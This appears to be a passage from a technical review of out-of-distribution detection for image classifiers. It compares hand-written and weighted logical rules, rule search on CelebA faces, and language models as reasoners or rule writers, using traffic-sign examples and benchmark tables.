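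Weights make almost no difference to the traffic-sign rules on their own. Each rule applies to one class, so a state can break only the rule for its reported class. The weighted score can rank a broken stop-sign rule above a broken priority-road rule, but it still gives every valid state the same score. Its AUROC was 0.8616, compared with 0.8617 for hard rules.

However, the weighted detector needed nearly all of the 43 rules. With only a few, it barely beat chance, because it has no basis for flagging an image when the reported class has no rule. Performance rose steadily as Kirchheim and Ortmeier added the others, and the stop-sign rule brought an especially large gain. Checking all 43 added several milliseconds per batch of images on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

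### Combining the rules with another detector

LogicOOD uses its second score only when the state is valid. The Markov logic detector uses both scores every time. It first converts the other detector's score into a share, $p_D(x)$, the proportion of ID inputs that would score at least as high. An ordinary input might have a share of 0.5 and a very unusual one 0.01. The combined score is the product

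$$D'(x) = D_M(x) \times p_D(x)$$

In the example with three rules, an ordinary image that satisfies all of them scores −10 × 0.5 = −5. An ordinary image that breaks the first rule scores −5 × 0.5 = −2.5. An image that satisfies every rule but that the other detector rates as very unusual scores −10 × 0.01 = −0.1. A broken rule or an unusual rating moves the score towards zero, the OOD end of the scale.

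The conversion to a share matters. Kirchheim and Ortmeier estimated the share by fitting a generalised extreme value distribution, a family of curves for modelling extreme values, to the scores of ID images. On traffic signs, combining the rules with the ensemble in this way gave an AUROC of 0.9988. Multiplying the raw scores instead gave 0.8616, the same as the rules alone.

Adding weighted rules improved the average AUROC of all eight detectors tested, on both signs and faces, and the weakest detectors gained the most. On signs, simplified Hopfield energy, a feature-based score, rose from 0.84 to 0.95, while the ensemble was already close to the maximum. On faces, the energy score rose from 0.45, which is worse than guessing, to 0.74.

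### Searching for rules about faces

No regulation governs which facial attributes go together, so Kirchheim and Ortmeier let an algorithm choose the rules for CelebA. They selected 14 attributes and formed 702 candidate rules, each consisting of one attribute, or its negation, or an "if ... then" link between two. Testing every possible set of candidates would have required $2^{702}$ trials. The algorithm makes a single pass instead:

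1. Start with an empty set of rules.
2. Add the next candidate and fit the weights to ID training images.
3. Measure the AUROC on a validation set that contains ID and OOD images.
4. Keep the candidate if the AUROC rises by more than 0.01, and otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat until no candidates remain.

This greedy search is fast, but it may not find the best set. The order of the candidates can affect the result, because a rule that would have helped earlier may add too little once a similar rule is in the set. The minimum gain of 0.01 keeps the set small. Without it, the algorithm kept 40 rules, which overfitted the validation images and did worse on new ones.

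The search returned five rules:

- Everyone is young.
- If a person wears heavy make-up, they have grey hair.
- If a person wears lipstick, they have grey hair.
- If a person wears lipstick, they have no beard.
- If a person is not male, they have no beard.

Kirchheim and Ortmeier compared hard and weighted rules on signs and faces, again averaging over ten runs.

| Method | Signs: AUROC | Signs: FPR95 | Faces: AUROC | Faces: FPR95 |
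|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.9980 | 0.86% | 0.834 | 43.1% |
| Hard rules with ensemble | 0.9985 | 0.48% | 0.545 | 76.6% |
| Weighted rules with ensemble | 0.9989 | 0.54% | 0.904 | 24.8% |
| Mahalanobis score | 0.9923 | 1.85% | 0.951 | 17.8% |
| Weighted rules with Mahalanobis | 0.9971 | 1.20% | 0.960 | 14.2% |

On faces, hard rules lowered the ensemble's AUROC from 0.83 to 0.54, while weighted rules raised it to 0.90. On signs, where the rules have no exceptions, hard and weighted rules performed nearly the same. Hard rules had a slightly lower FPR95, but the difference is smaller than the standard error of either figure. The Mahalanobis score performed better on faces than the ensemble with weighted rules, and adding the rules to it improved it only slightly.

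The comparison on faces overstates the case for weights, because the search chose rules that work well after the weights are fitted, and some of them make no sense as strict requirements. According to the blogger Yumi's table of label frequencies in CelebA, 77% of the faces count as young, 47% wear lipstick and 4% have grey hair. The first rule, taken strictly, therefore rejects the 23% that don't count as young. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026), an audit of the dataset's labels, reports a correlation of 0.25 between youth and lipstick. With Yumi's figures, this implies that about 42% of faces are both young and wearing lipstick. At most 4% of all faces can be in this group and have grey hair, so at least another 38% break the lipstick rule.

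The five rules would thus reject at least 60% of ordinary faces if they were applied strictly and the faces were labeled accurately. Consistent with this, hard rules alone had an AUROC of 0.51, meaning they rejected OOD images only about 2 percentage points more often than faces. A fairer comparison would search separately for rules that work well without weights.

### Odd rules and negative weights

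A search would probably keep the rule that people in heavy make-up have grey hair because the rule's weight is negative. An "if ... then" rule about two yes-or-no attributes holds in three of their four combinations, so it would hold 75% of the time if all four were equally common. In CelebA, 39% of faces have heavy make-up and 4% have grey hair, so this rule holds for at most about 65% of faces. Fitted on its own, it would get a weight of about −0.5 or lower. The corresponding rule about lipstick would get about −0.8 or lower.

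Richardson and Domingos point out that a rule with a negative weight is equivalent to its negation with a positive weight. The negation of "if heavy make-up, then grey hair" is "heavy make-up and no grey hair", so with a negative weight, the odd rule lowers the outlier score of images in which the detectors report heavy make-up and no grey hair. Many CelebA portraits fit that description. The photographs of textures used as OOD images in the search probably fit it less often, so the rule can help tell the two apart even though it is false as a statement about people.

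These weights are estimated for each rule in isolation. Rules that share attributes affect each other's weights, and Richardson and Domingos caution that such weights can no longer be interpreted individually. The CelebA rules overlap heavily. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* reports a correlation of 0.80 between the labels for heavy make-up and lipstick, so the two rules about grey hair describe largely the same pictures.

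Negative weights can also distort the combined score, because the product formula assumes that $D_M$ is negative. If the negative weights outweighed the positive ones, $D_M$ would be positive, and an image that the other detector rated as unusual would get a lower combined score instead of a higher one. This is probably rare on CelebA, because the two rules about beards hold for nearly every face and should have large positive weights. An engineer could prevent it by replacing each rule that has a negative weight with its negation.

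Some of the learned rules are also unfair. Kirchheim and Ortmeier single out "if not male, then no beard", which treats bearded women as anomalies. "Everyone is young" probably has a wider effect, since it would raise the outlier score of every face that the detector considers not young. The make-up and lipstick rules may disadvantage men. Both attributes correlate strongly and negatively with the label "male" in the audit of CelebA (−0.67 and −0.79), so a score that favours made-up faces without grey hair would favour women's portraits. Comparing false rejections by age and sex would test these inferences.

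Kirchheim and Ortmeier argue that such biases are easier to find in explicit rules than in a neural network's parameters, and that a person can adjust a rule's weight by hand. This is an advantage, but the reader needs to see the weights as well as the rules. Someone who saw only "if heavy make-up, then grey hair" could easily conclude the opposite of what the detector does.

### Rules that depend on the outliers in the search

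The LogicOOD rules for colour and shape require no OOD images, but the rule search needs them because it keeps a rule only if it helps to separate faces from a particular set of outliers. To measure how much the choice of outliers matters, Kirchheim and Ortmeier ran the search once with each of their OOD datasets, combined the resulting rules with the Mahalanobis score and tested the detector on the other datasets. Most of the rule sets improved on the Mahalanobis score alone, but the rules found with Gaussian noise (random pixels) made detection worse.

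Noise probably produces a narrow range of states that a few rules can exclude without capturing much about faces. Kirchheim and Ortmeier conclude that the search needs varied and realistic outliers. This weakens the comparison with hand-written rules, since a designer who has such outliers could also train a classifier on them directly. When Kirchheim and Ortmeier did train a network on example outliers and added it as another concept, the AUROC of the weighted rules with the ensemble rose from 0.90 to 0.97 on faces.

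*When Rule Violations Are Rare* (Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2026) takes rules supplied by people and trains a separate network to judge whether an image satisfies each one. This is difficult because ordinary data may contain no violations. The paper's solution, chimera training, combines internal features from different images. For a rule that stop signs are red, one could pair the features that indicate a stop sign in one photograph with the features that indicate blue in another. Both photographs are ordinary, but the combined features break the rule, and the correct training label follows from the rule.

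On images and videos, this method detected violations better than multiplying the concept probabilities as if they were independent, and better than training only on features from the same image. Most of the gain came from the artificial violations, since one large network trained on them did nearly as well as a network divided to match the structure of the rule. The method needs concept labels for training, but it doesn't need real anomalies or near-perfect concept detectors. Someone still has to write each rule, and a rule with new parts requires further training.

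## Asking a language model whether the detected concepts fit together

Kirchheim and Ortmeier replaced LogicOOD's solver with a language model in *Language Models as Reasoners for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, published in *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security. SAFECOMP 2024 Workshops* (2024). The paper divides the detector into five stages: input, perception, instruction synthesis, reasoning and score calculation. Concept detectors perform the perception stage, as in LogicOOD. Instruction synthesis builds the prompt, and score calculation turns the language model's answer into an outlier score.

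The language models of 2024 were much weaker than current ones, so the design is of more lasting interest than that year's performance figures. Later work has mostly taken other approaches. The 2025 detector by Kirchheim and Ortmeier returned to explicit rules and added weights to them. Its experiments compare those rules with LogicOOD and conventional scores, but not with a language model. The visual methods described in the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) use language models to supply knowledge about possible outliers, not to judge states.

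The blue stop sign shows what each stage involves. Suppose the class network reports "stop sign" with a probability of 98%, the shape network "octagon" with 97% and the colour network "blue" with 90%. All numbers given for this sign are illustrative. The three MSP scores, with 1 added to keep them positive, are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10, and their average is 0.05. If the threshold is 0.30, the ensemble accepts the sign, because the average depends only on how confident each network is in its own answer and not on whether the answers agree.

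### Putting the state into words

The simplest description is a sentence such as "a stop sign that is octagonal and blue", which a program can fill in from a template. But the words in the template were chosen for a solver, which only compares symbols. For example, LogicOOD's state for a priority-road sign is "priority road, yellow, square". The German sign is a square standing on one corner, which most people would call a diamond. A language model could reject the correct state just because of the word "square", so the description should define its terms, for example by saying that "square" includes one standing on its corner.

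The description also has to make clear whether the properties are facts or detector reports. "The sign is blue" describes a strange object, while "The colour detector reported blue" leaves open that the sign is red and the detector was wrong, perhaps because of evening light. A language model might then attribute the mismatch to a detector error and accept the image. The prompt needs to instruct the model to treat a probable detector error as a reason to reject, since the system should not act on a state it can't rely on.

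The prompt could include the detectors' confidence, such as "blue 90%, red 8%". This would help when the colour network gives blue 51% and red 47%, because a mismatch is then weak evidence that the input is out-of-distribution. But neural networks' confidences are often wrong on exactly the inputs that matter. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the logits by a constant fitted on held-out data before applying the softmax. Kirchheim and colleagues tried it on LogicOOD's detectors. It made no significant difference on signs or fruit, and on primates the AUROC fell slightly, from 0.922 to 0.917. It also can't affect a check that uses only each detector's top answer, because dividing all the logits by the same constant doesn't change which answer is on top.

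Some properties are easier to add in words than in logical rules. LogicOOD's concepts take values from fixed lists, so a continuous property such as the angle of a sign would need rules about numerical intervals. Kirchheim and colleagues consider this a minor limitation because Prolog can handle numbers. But someone still has to choose the intervals, whereas a prompt can just include "rotated by 170 degrees".

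However the prompt is worded, the language model receives only what the detectors reported. If the colour network calls a blue stop sign red, the language model receives a description of an ordinary stop sign. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Also You Need*, similarly argue that current methods using language models to suggest outliers rely too much on knowledge expressed in text and neglect the image.

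### Asking the right question

"Is this description consistent?" is a poor question to ask a language model, because a blue octagonal stop sign is contradictory only given the rule that stop signs are red. A solver has that rule in its knowledge base, but a language model has to supply it, and will do so only if the question asks for knowledge about signs as well as logic.

Models can also make the reverse mistake and treat falsehood as inconsistency. *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves* (2024) asked two versions of ChatGPT to rate the consistency of pairs of claims. The older version rated one pair 0 on the grounds that the earth is not flat, which is a reason to think a claim is false, not that two claims conflict. The newer version, ChatGPT 4, did not make such errors.

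Even a question about signs can mean several things. Someone might ask whether a blue stop sign could exist, whether it would be legal in Germany, whether it is common, or whether photographs of one were in the training set. The answers differ, and only the last bears directly on whether the input is OOD. A reasonable prompt for the example would be:

> A classifier was trained on photographs of 43 kinds of German road signs, listed below. For a new image, separate detectors reported the class as stop sign, the shape as octagon and the colour as blue. Would an undamaged German sign of this class have this shape and colour? If a detector may have made a mistake, answer no.

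The designer can rely on the language model's own knowledge or add the rule that a stop sign is a red octagon to the prompt. With the rule, the model applies a stated fact instead of recalling one. This makes its verdict easier to predict when the rule agrees with common knowledge, but the verdict is less reliable when they conflict. *FregeLogic at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reviews evidence of content effects, in which the believability of a statement interferes with a model's judgement of whether an argument is logically valid. The same problem could arise if a classifier had been trained on a toy set with blue stop signs and the prompt contained the rule "stop signs are blue". As a remedy, FregeLogic combines several language models with formal solvers, which would have no difficulty applying the rule about blue stop signs.

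The amount of material in the prompt also matters. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) compared ways to find conflicts between rules in documents that specify how an AI model should behave. This task resembles checking a state, but the rules are longer and vaguer.

| Method | Conflicts reported | Confirmed on validation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 16 | 0 |
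| Related rules grouped, no verifier | 221 | 3 |
| Verifier, rules grouped by document section | 8 | 1 |
| Verifier, related rules grouped | 13 | 5 |

The verifier received one small group of rules at a time, with the context needed to interpret them. It did best when each group contained related rules, even if they came from different sections. The percentages are rough because there were only five confirmed conflicts, but the difference between 221 reports and 13 is large. This difference suggests giving the reasoner the rule for the reported class and definitions of its terms, instead of all 43 rules.

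Following that advice can make the language model unnecessary. Once a program has looked up the rule "stop sign: red, octagon", it can compare the rule with the detected concepts "blue, octagon" in one line of code. Rules in the prompt are more useful when they are incomplete, have exceptions or use words that don't match the detectors' vocabulary.

### A yes or no, a probability or several votes

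Some models miss far more contradictions than others. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tested models on 380 contradictory descriptions of where objects were on a fictional map. The models could either infer how two objects were related or point out the contradiction. GPT-4o pointed it out in 15% of cases and o4-mini in 99%. Models that reason at length before answering generally did better, but their results varied, with o1-mini at 91% and DeepSeek-R1 at 58%. All of these models are now old. The test also had no consistent inputs, so a model that always reported a contradiction would have scored 100%. The contradictions were between statements in the prompt, whereas the blue stop sign conflicts only with something the prompt may leave out.

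A yes-or-no answer is the easiest to use. For the blue stop sign, the answer would be "no" and the system would reject the image. But a binary answer cannot rank the blue sign against a stop sign whose colour the detector called "orange", even though the orange one is more likely to be a red sign in poor light.

Asking for a probability separates these cases. The language model might give a 95% chance that the blue sign's properties do not fit together and a 40% chance for the orange sign's. But it generates these figures as text, so states rated at 40% may not be invalid 40% of the time. A designer can check this on ID images and a set of states known to be invalid. Some models also provide the probability they assign to "yes" or "no" as the next word of the answer. This gives a finer scale from a single call but needs the same check.

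A third possibility is to ask the model several times and use the fraction of rejections as the score, so four rejections in five calls give 0.8. *VERUS-LM* (2025) describes a similar approach in LINC, which has a language model translate a problem into first-order logic several times, runs a solver on each translation and takes the majority answer. Voting in LINC guards against translation mistakes, but a state made of three labels needs no such translation, so voting on it guards only against variation in the model's verdict.

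The benefit of majority voting depends on whether the errors are independent. If each verdict were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of five would be right about 99.1% of the time. But voting doesn't correct errors that a model makes consistently. If a model has wrongly learned that German priority-road signs are white, it would make the same mistake in all five calls. Separate tests are needed to measure how stable verdicts are in practice.

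The spread of answers can itself be useful. *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves* collected repeated numerical ratings from ChatGPT 4 and found that they varied more for pairs of claims whose relation was ambiguous. The paper proposes treating a wide or two-peaked spread as a signal to reword the prompt or pass the case to a more powerful model. In an OOD detector, the case could also go to a person. Whoever receives it needs the image as well as the description, because the ambiguity may come from a detector's mistake.

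### Combining the answer with the detectors' own scores

Let $v$ be the language model's estimate, between 0 and 1, that the properties do not fit together. It can be a yes-or-no answer, a stated probability or a share of votes. Let $D$ be the ensemble's outlier score, scaled to run from 0 to 1. LogicOOD's formula carries over directly: if $v$ is at least 0.5 the image gets the top score, and otherwise it keeps $D$. A softer version blends the two:

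$$D_{\text{blend}} = (1 - v)\,D + v$$

When $v$ is 0 this is the ensemble's score, and when $v$ is 1 it is the top score. Another version copies the product that Kirchheim and Ortmeier used for weighted rules:

$$D_{\text{product}} = -(1 - v) \times p_D$$

Again, $p_D$ is the share of ID inputs that score at least as high as this one on the other detector. The most ordinary images score near −1 and the most suspicious near 0. The table shows the results of all three for four images, using illustrative numbers.

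| Image and reported state | $D$ | $p_D$ | $v$ | Hard | Blend | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stop sign: red octagon | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 | −0.39 |
| Blue stop sign: blue octagon | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 | −0.02 |
| Priority-road sign: yellow square | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.43 | −0.24 |
| Wall that looks like a stop sign: red octagon | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.41 | −0.01 |

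With a threshold of 0.30, the hard rule and the blend both reject the blue stop sign, which the ensemble alone accepted. Both also reject the wall, because they keep the ensemble's doubt in the score when the state is valid. They differ on the priority-road sign, where the word "square" made the language model unsure. The hard rule ignores this 40% doubt and accepts the sign, while the blend wrongly rejects it. The product gives this sign a score well away from those of the two suspicious images, so a threshold of −0.05 would classify all four images correctly. A soft score is therefore better only if the language model's moderate doubts are usually justified, which a designer can check on ID images before choosing a formula.

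The product needs a good estimate of $p_D$. With the generalised extreme value distribution that Kirchheim and Ortmeier chose, the weighted rules improved slightly on the traffic-sign ensemble. The AUROC was 0.9907 with a normal distribution and 0.9860 with a log-normal one, both worse than the ensemble's 0.9980 without any rules. For a different detector, the log-normal distribution did nearly as well as the best. The same problem arises if a language model replaces the rules, and a badly chosen distribution could hide a real improvement made by the model. One way to avoid choosing a distribution is to store the scores of a few thousand ID images and count how many are at least as high as the new image's score.

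### Why wrongly rejecting a valid state costs more

With the hard rule, accepting a state does little harm because the image keeps its ensemble score. A language model that accepted every state would leave the ensemble's scores unchanged. A wrong rejection does much more harm because it can affect every photograph of a certain sign.

Suppose that 5% of ID images show priority-road signs and that the language model rejects their usual state but otherwise gives the same verdicts as the hand-written rules. All of these images then get the top score. Each one ties with the roughly 72% of OOD images that the rules reject, which counts as half a point per pair, and is ranked wrongly against the other 28%, which counts as zero. Its average therefore falls from almost 1 point per pair to about 0.36, and the AUROC falls by about 0.05 × 0.64, or 0.032. The rules had raised the ensemble's AUROC on signs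 by only 0.0008, so this one mistake would lower the AUROC by about 40 times as much as the whole knowledge base had raised it.

A mistake about one of the 1,677 invalid states will usually matter far less, since OOD images are spread over many of them. The spread is uneven, and some invalid states may be common, but the ensemble may still detect the OOD images in those states.

The 43 valid states are few enough to check by hand. The designer can give each one to the language model, read the rejections, and correct the vocabulary or the prompt until all 43 pass. It also makes sense to tell the model to reject only clear mismatches.

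For traffic signs, one can ask the language model about all 1,720 states before the system goes into use and store the answers, which takes 8,600 calls at five votes per state. The running system then looks up each answer, so a car approaching a junction doesn't have to wait for a language model, and the same state always gets the same verdict. This doesn't work if the prompt includes confidences or angles, because there are then too many possible descriptions to ask about in advance.

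### What is usual in the world and what was in the training set

A language model's knowledge comes from text about the world, but whether an input is OOD depends on one training set. The model's judgment of whether concepts fit together matches the input's OOD status for the red octagonal stop sign and for most of the absurd combinations. However, the model can accept a combination that is absent from the training set or reject one that is in it.

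A language model could correctly judge a combination of concepts plausible even though the classifier was never trained on it. For example, "stop sign, triangle, red" describes a Japanese stop sign, which is a red triangle pointing down, but a classifier trained on German signs has no such sign in its training data. Even a blue stop sign is not clearly implausible, because some private roads in Hawaii have them. The more a language model has learned about the world's roads, the more such exceptions it can cite for accepting an input that the classifier was not trained on.

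The language model can also reject inputs that were common in the classifier's training data. German keep-right signs are blue circles, but in the United States they are white rectangles, so a prompt that leaves out the country can lead the model to reject valid signs. A more extreme case is a classifier trained on infrared images, in which every sign is grey. "Stop sign, octagon, grey" is then normal, and rejecting it would make the system useless for stop signs.

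As with the blue stop sign, whether accepting the Japanese sign is a mistake depends on whether the detector should flag rare inputs or wrong labels. For catching wrong labels, a language model's knowledge of the world can work better than a list of German signs, provided the classifier labelled the sign "stop". But a classifier trained in Germany might well label it "give way", since the German give-way sign is also a red-edged triangle pointing down. The state "give way, triangle, red" would pass both the written rules and the language model's check, so the car would not stop.

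Hallucinated descriptions caused the damage that Dai and colleagues found, but the Japanese stop sign shows that true statements can also mislead. Even a language model that never hallucinated would therefore need information about the training set.

The obvious remedy is to describe the training data in the prompt. A sentence naming the country and the kind of camera would be enough for the keep-right sign and the infrared images. A list of the classes would help more, and with a table of every state in the training data and how often each occurred, the language model would have to guess almost nothing. But given a complete table, a program could look up the state without a language model. The language model is most useful when the designer can describe the training data in general terms but can't list its contents.

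CelebA's face images can cover at most about 0.00002% of the possible combinations of its attributes, so nearly every combination is missing from the data, including many that describe ordinary people. Rejecting every combination that is missing would therefore reject far too many faces. A reasoner has to generalise, and a language model could do so by drawing on the fact that grey hair is unusual but possible on a young person. The prompt would still need to include that CelebA consists of celebrities and that its annotators made many mistakes.

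Another approach compares two versions of the same model. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) scores text by the ratio of the probability that the original language model assigns to it to the probability assigned by a copy fine-tuned on ID text. As an outlier score this is

$$D_{\text{ratio}}(x) = \log p_{\text{original}}(x) - \log p_{\text{tuned}}(x)$$

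The original model represents the world in general, and the tuned copy represents the training distribution. The method was designed for text inputs, but one could apply it to states written as sentences. Suppose the original model gives "a red triangular stop sign" a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a copy tuned on descriptions of German signs gives it 1 in 1,000,000. The score is $\log 1000$, about 6.9. For "a red octagonal stop sign", the probabilities might be 1 in 500 and 1 in 50, for a score of about −2.3. The high score now marks the Japanese sign as unusual, though it is plausible under the original model. However, the designer has to fine-tune a model and gets a number instead of a verdict that refers to colour or shape. For 43 signs, a table of counts would work as well.

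### Comparisons that isolate the reasoner's contribution

A study that adds a language model to a detector and also switches to a better neural network could easily attribute the network's gains to the language model. In Kirchheim and Ortmeier's traffic-sign tests, replacing a small ResNet with a vision transformer raised the plain ensemble's AUROC from 0.968 to 0.999. Adding weighted rules raised the AUROC by 0.012 with the ResNet, but left it unchanged to three decimal places with the transformer.

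The remedy is to keep the concept detectors fixed, store the states and confidences they output, and give the same states to every reasoner. The main comparison is between no reasoner, hand-written rules and the language model. LogicOOD's experiments already include the first two, since the ensemble has no reasoner. A few more variants show where any difference comes from.

| Reasoner | What the comparison shows |
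|---|---|
| None: ensemble score only | The level that every reasoner has to beat |
| Hand-written rules and a solver | How much checking the state adds |
| Language model with the same rules in the prompt | Whether it applies rules as reliably as the solver |
| Language model with a description of the training data but no rules | Whether its knowledge can replace the written rules |
| Language model with neither | How much the description of the training data helps |
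| Table of states seen in training | Whether counting would have been enough |

Each reasoner should be tested both alone and combined with the ensemble. The tests of a reasoner alone should report the shares of OOD and ID inputs it rejects. The combined tests should use the same formula for every reasoner, so that they don't compare a hard rule for the solver with a carefully tuned blend for the language model. If the prompt is tuned on a set of OOD images, those images should also be available for tuning the other reasoners.

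Small differences need to be tested over repeated runs. When Kirchheim and Ortmeier added weighted rules to the ensemble on traffic signs, the AUROC rose by less than 0.001. Over ten training runs, this gain was statistically significant and large relative to the variation between runs (a Cohen's $d$ of about 1.27). A gain can therefore be reliable but too small to matter to an operator. With a language model, results can vary both when the detectors are retrained and when the model is asked again for its verdicts, and a study should report these two sources of variation separately.

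Whether an experiment tests the reasoner depends on the choice of images. In 2025, Kirchheim and Ortmeier again used unrelated pictures as OOD data, such as indoor scenes, plants and random noise. A better test would add recoloured signs and foreign signs. For foreign signs, the answer depends on whether the reasoner uses knowledge of the world or of the training set. For both kinds of sign, it would be worth running every reasoner again on states corrected by a person, to exclude the detectors' errors.

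A language model can at best match the solver on the German signs, so the interesting result there would be a list of the states on which their answers differ. The list will be short enough to read if the language model does well. Faces leave more room for improvement. Weighted rules reached an AUROC of 0.90 there with the ensemble, and a language model should be compared against that figure using the same detectors. The search for those rules used OOD images, which a language model doesn't need, so even matching 0.90 would be an achievement.

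## Having a language model write the knowledge in advance

Before the detector goes into use, a designer can have a language model judge all 1,720 traffic-sign states and store its verdicts. The designer can also have the model write the rules for judging them. A person can read 43 rules in a few minutes, whereas checking 1,720 verdicts takes hours. At run time a solver applies the rules, as in LogicOOD. Knowledge that is awkward to express in logic can stay in words, such as a phrase about a hen's beak, and a smaller model that matches text to images scores each image against them.

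### Drafting one rule and testing it on ID data

Take the German priority-road sign, a yellow square with a white border, standing on one corner. The designer gives the language model the list of classes and the permitted colours and shapes, and asks for one rule per class in a fixed form. Suppose the first draft is

$$\text{class}(x) = \text{priority road} \rightarrow \text{colour}(x) = \text{white} \wedge \text{shape}(x) = \text{diamond}$$

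The shape detector can output "square" but not "diamond", so no priority-road sign could satisfy this rule. A program can catch the mistake without any images by checking each word against the lists of permitted values. The designer sends the rule back to the model, and the second draft has "white" and "square". This draft runs without errors in Prolog, but it is false, perhaps because the model used the border's color.

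The designer can find the false rule by testing it on ID data. Suppose people labelled 300 held-out photographs "priority road", and the colour detector reports yellow on 294 of them and white on 6. The rule, which requires white, would reject 98% of these ordinary signs. An engineer looks at a few of the photographs to check that the rule is wrong, not the detector, then changes "white" to "yellow". The corrected rule rejects the 6 signs with a misread colour and any with a misread shape.

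A test with more photographs can find rarer exceptions. If a rule fails on 2% of ordinary signs, a sample of 50 will contain no failure 36% of the time, and a sample of 300 only 0.2% of the time. If 300 photographs show no failure, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 1%.

In-distribution (ID) data can reveal rules that are too strict, but not rules that are too loose. The rule "Priority-road signs are yellow or white squares" would pass on nearly every photograph, but it would also accept a white square that the class network mistook for a priority-road sign. Counting the states that each rule allows catches this error for German signs, because each class should have exactly one colour and shape. For faces, nobody knows the right count, so a person has to judge the rules or test them on states that should be invalid.

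The source of the concept labels can also invalidate the test. Kirchheim and colleagues derived the labels from each sign's class. Anyone who can do that already has the rules, so a language model's draft adds nothing. If the designer instead used the draft to produce the labels, the colour network would learn to output "white" for priority-road signs, and the false rule would pass. The test works only if the colour detector learned its colours from another source, such as separately annotated images.

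### True statements about things no image shows

A language model that writes rules from class names alone can produce rules that are true but useless for the images being classified. "A stop sign stands at a junction", for example, doesn't help with photographs cropped so closely that no junction is visible. *Concept-RuleNet* (Sinha, Xiong and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reports many such rules. One rule for basophils, a kind of white blood cell, required the "presence of an allergic stimulus". Basophils play a part in allergies, but a microscope image of one cell doesn't show the allergy. For satellite images of farmland, the model wrote rules about grazing livestock and tractors.

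Their remedy is to show the training images to a multimodal model first and have it list what is visible. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then writes properties with those lists in the prompt, joins up to three of them into a rule and rates how strongly each rule implies its class. Only rules rated above 0.7 survive. At run time, a multimodal model estimates the probability that each property is present, and the score for class $y$ is

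$$\text{score}(y) = \max_{l \in L_y} \, \min_{s \in l} \, p(\text{yes} \mid x, s)$$

where $L_y$ is the set of rules for that class and $s$ is a property in rule $l$. The minimum explains why ungrounded properties do so much harm. A rule whose properties score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.1, however well the first two fit.

The multimodal model InstructBLIP alone classified 41.3% of satellite images correctly. Adding rules written from class names raised this to 48.0%, and rules written with the image lists raised it to 57.3%. Most of the second gain came from using the lists when the language model searched for further properties, and a smaller part came from using them to rate the finished rules.

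These results are for classifying known classes, not detecting OOD inputs, and they are uneven. On blood cells, accuracy was below 20% with every multimodal model. The rating step is a weak check because the same language model writes and rates the rules. For an OOD detector, it would be more convincing to measure how often each property appears in ID images, which would catch a rule that every basophil image shows an allergic stimulus.

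### A prover that checks descriptions of images

*LogicAD* (Jin, Feng and colleagues, 2025) inspects products using a multimodal model, a language model and a theorem prover. The main test set contains photographs with logical anomalies, such as a breakfast box with the wrong combination of fruit. GPT-4o describes each photograph three times by answering guided questions about the whole image and cropped regions of it, and a filter removes any description that differs too much from the others. A language model then turns the description into facts such as left(apple, 1), which means one apple on the left.

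The language model also turns a written account of a normal box into rules. In the paper's example, the left side must hold either an apple and no nectarine or a nectarine and no apple. But people leave a lot out of a description because a reader would take it for granted, so LogicAD adds statements of four kinds:

- "Tangerine" and "mandarin" name the same thing, while "tangerine" and "apple" do not.
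- Each object has only one count in each place.
- Objects that the rules never mention do not belong in the box.
- If the rules mention an object and the description does not, its count is zero.

The third statement catches an insect on the plate, and the fourth catches a missing tangerine. Prover9, an automated theorem prover, then checks whether the rules contradict the description. If $\Gamma$ stands for the rules and added statements, and $\Sigma_0$ for the facts about the photograph, the system reports an anomaly when

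$$\Gamma \models \neg \Sigma_0$$

meaning that the facts cannot all be true if the rules hold. For an explanation, the system searches for a set of facts that still causes the contradiction but no longer does if any one of them is removed. In a box with one apple and one nectarine, either fruit alone would be acceptable, so the explanation is the pair.

The prover reached an F1 score of 0.833. An alternative without logic, which compares numerical representations of the normal description and the new one, reached 0.837 with the threshold that gave the best result. Since the prover needs no threshold, it provides explanations with little or no loss of accuracy.

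The choice of multimodal model matters more. With the comparison method, Jin and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.860 using GPT-4o and 0.733 using LLaVA 1.5. GPT-4o counted much less accurately when a picture contained many identical objects, and no prover can correct a wrong count. Jin and colleagues also report large gains from the guided questions and the cropped regions, but the starting AUROC was 0.234. Reversing that score would have given 0.766, so it's hard to tell how much those two steps contributed.

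LogicAD does only part of its work before deployment. The rules for a normal box stay fixed, but LogicAD must call models to describe each new photograph and turn the description into facts, which takes a few seconds on average. A detector with trained colour and shape networks doesn't need these calls because its state is already expressed in the solver's vocabulary.

### Whether a solver is still worth having

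A language model can apply rules itself or leave that to a solver. *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026) compared the two approaches with four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models either reasoned step by step in words or translated the problem into first-order logic for a solver to work out the answer. Each method got a single attempt, and a translation that would not run counted as a random guess.

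On three standard benchmarks, the solver method and step-by-step reasoning both scored above 96% with every model, and the solver changed each model's average by less than one point. On synthetic problems, the two methods had nearly identical accuracy up to five steps, but the solver method led by 5 points at six to nine steps, by 8 at ten to thirteen and by 14 at fourteen to seventeen. From the shallowest to the deepest problems, the solver method kept 76.7% of its accuracy, compared with 62.2% for step-by-step reasoning.

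Problems with many rules showed a similar pattern. Between the fifth of problems with the fewest rules and the fifth with the most, accuracy fell from 89.0% to 65.1% for reasoning in words and from 90.9% to 75.7% with the solver. Some of the drop may reflect depth, since depth and the number of rules were not independent. These figures may also understate the gap between the two methods, because Wang and colleagues discarded synthetic problems when a language model's direct answer disagreed with the solver's. This probably removed some of the problems that are hardest to reason through in words.

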